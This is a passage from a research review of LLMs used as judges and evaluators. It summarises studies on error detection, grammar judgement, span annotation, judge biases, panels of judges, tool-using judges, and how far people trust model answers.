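| Language errors | 30% / 43% | 9% / 52% |
| Irrelevant or redundant content | 17% / 69% | 24% / 44% |

GPT-4 did better than the crowd workers on every measure. When crowd workers said that a summary didn't match its article, they were right 8% of the time. Since 9.6% of all summaries had this fault, picking summaries at random would have worked about as well.

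But GPT-4 missed more than half of the badly organised summaries. It flagged about a quarter of all the summaries for this fault, while the developers found it in 41%, so a team relying on GPT-4 would greatly underestimate how common the fault is. The developers also missed some spelling mistakes that models caught.

Models can also write a language well without being good at spotting errors in it. In *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), professional linguists wrote test sentences in 30 languages, based on grammatical features that English lacks, and more than 50 models had to say whether each sentence was correct. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most models scored close to chance, including models that translated competently. Most of the errors came from accepting ungrammatical sentences.

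The linguists picked the sentences that were hardest for current models, so the scores don't show how often models miss ordinary mistakes. Burkert and colleagues suggest that models accept errors that are common in their training text. If so, a model is likely to overlook the same errors when it writes and when it judges.

On other tasks, models report too many errors. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had six models mark faults in short texts based on data, such as weather forecasts and football reports, and mark propaganda techniques in news articles. The researchers checked a sample of 216 marks and judged 49.5% of them fully correct. The models flagged harmless rounding, put real faults in the wrong category, and in one case wrongly reported that wind speed data were missing. GPT-4o sometimes marked a passage as an error but wrote in its explanation that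 the passage was accurate.

Crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test did no better on the texts based on data, where 45.3% of their marks were correct. They cost about $500 per thousand texts, compared with $3.60 for OpenAI's o3-mini. The models' correct marks often covered different passages from the crowd workers', so each group probably missed many faults that the other found. Because Kasner and colleagues checked only the marks that people and models made, the percentages of correct marks don't show how many faults both missed.

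### Which biases are human and which are not

LLM judges share several weaknesses with human readers. They tend to pick longer answers, and the order of two answers can change their choice. Khan and colleagues therefore limited the length of arguments and ran model judges on every debate twice, swapping the order of the debaters the second time.

One fault can also affect a model's judgement of another. Li and colleagues found that models marked down some well-organised summaries for poor organisation because the summaries contradicted the article. Crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment made a similar mistake when they marked summaries of the wrong article as factually false.

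Other biases are specific to models. LLM judges tend to favour text that they would be likely to write themselves, which helps explain why models in Epoch AI's tests preferred their own output to better human work. Judges also differ in how they treat length. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 penalised very short summaries, while Llama 3 70B tended to call long ones irrelevant.

A panel of different judges can cancel out some of these differences. Li and colleagues got slightly better results by averaging the scores of three strong models than by using the best one alone, but averaging the scores of three weaker models often made the results worse. Averaging can't remove a preference that all the judges share.

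Discussion among the judges can make them less accurate if they are too similar. Carro and colleagues gave some model judges a true belief about the topic and others a false one, then had them discuss a debate. Among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% during the discussion, a change that could be due to chance. In panels of seven that mixed different models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. When three copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell significantly, from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came mainly from panels in which two of the three judges had started with the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

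### Judges with tools

A judge that runs a program doesn't have to rely on how the code looks. Findeis and colleagues, whose web-search judge checked factual claims, also built a judge that could run code. They tested it on 310 difficult programming problems, each with a correct solution from an existing collection and a wrong one written by GPT-4.

Without tools, the judges chose the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. They may have preferred GPT-4's style, since most of them were GPT-4 models. One of the better judges rose from 38% to 72% when it could run the code.

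Tools did not help on every kind of task. On hard arithmetic problems, the best judge without tools beat every judge with tools. On simple programming tasks, where judges were already right more than 97% of the time, running code lowered accuracy by up to 9%. The researchers examined 30 of the errors that judges with tools made on general requests. In 9 cases the system had chosen the wrong tool, for example by checking facts when the better answer was a refusal on safety grounds.

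A tool also produces evidence that a person can check. If a judge's report includes a test in which a program returned 33.33 instead of 33.34, a programmer can run the same test, but a bare verdict that the code "looks correct" includes no test to repeat.

### When the reader has to trust the model

People often can't repeat the check, so they have to decide how much to believe the model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this by giving 192 people questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, first alone and then after talking to an OpenAI model. They knew the model was usually right but not always. Its own answers were right on exactly three of the four questions.

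With the model's help, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying all its answers. They corrected some of its mistakes but rejected even more of its right answers.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a debate with one turn. They ended at 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement was not significantly larger. They followed the model less, so they did better on the questions it had got wrong but also missed some that it had got right.

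Doing research did not reliably protect people from wrong answers either. In a second experiment, participants became more confident in the model's long answers after looking online for evidence about them, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model scored higher than both the model alone and people alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants did well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest. People can outscore a model this way without catching any of its errors in subjects they don't know, and their advantage shrinks as the model gets better at the questions they can already answer.
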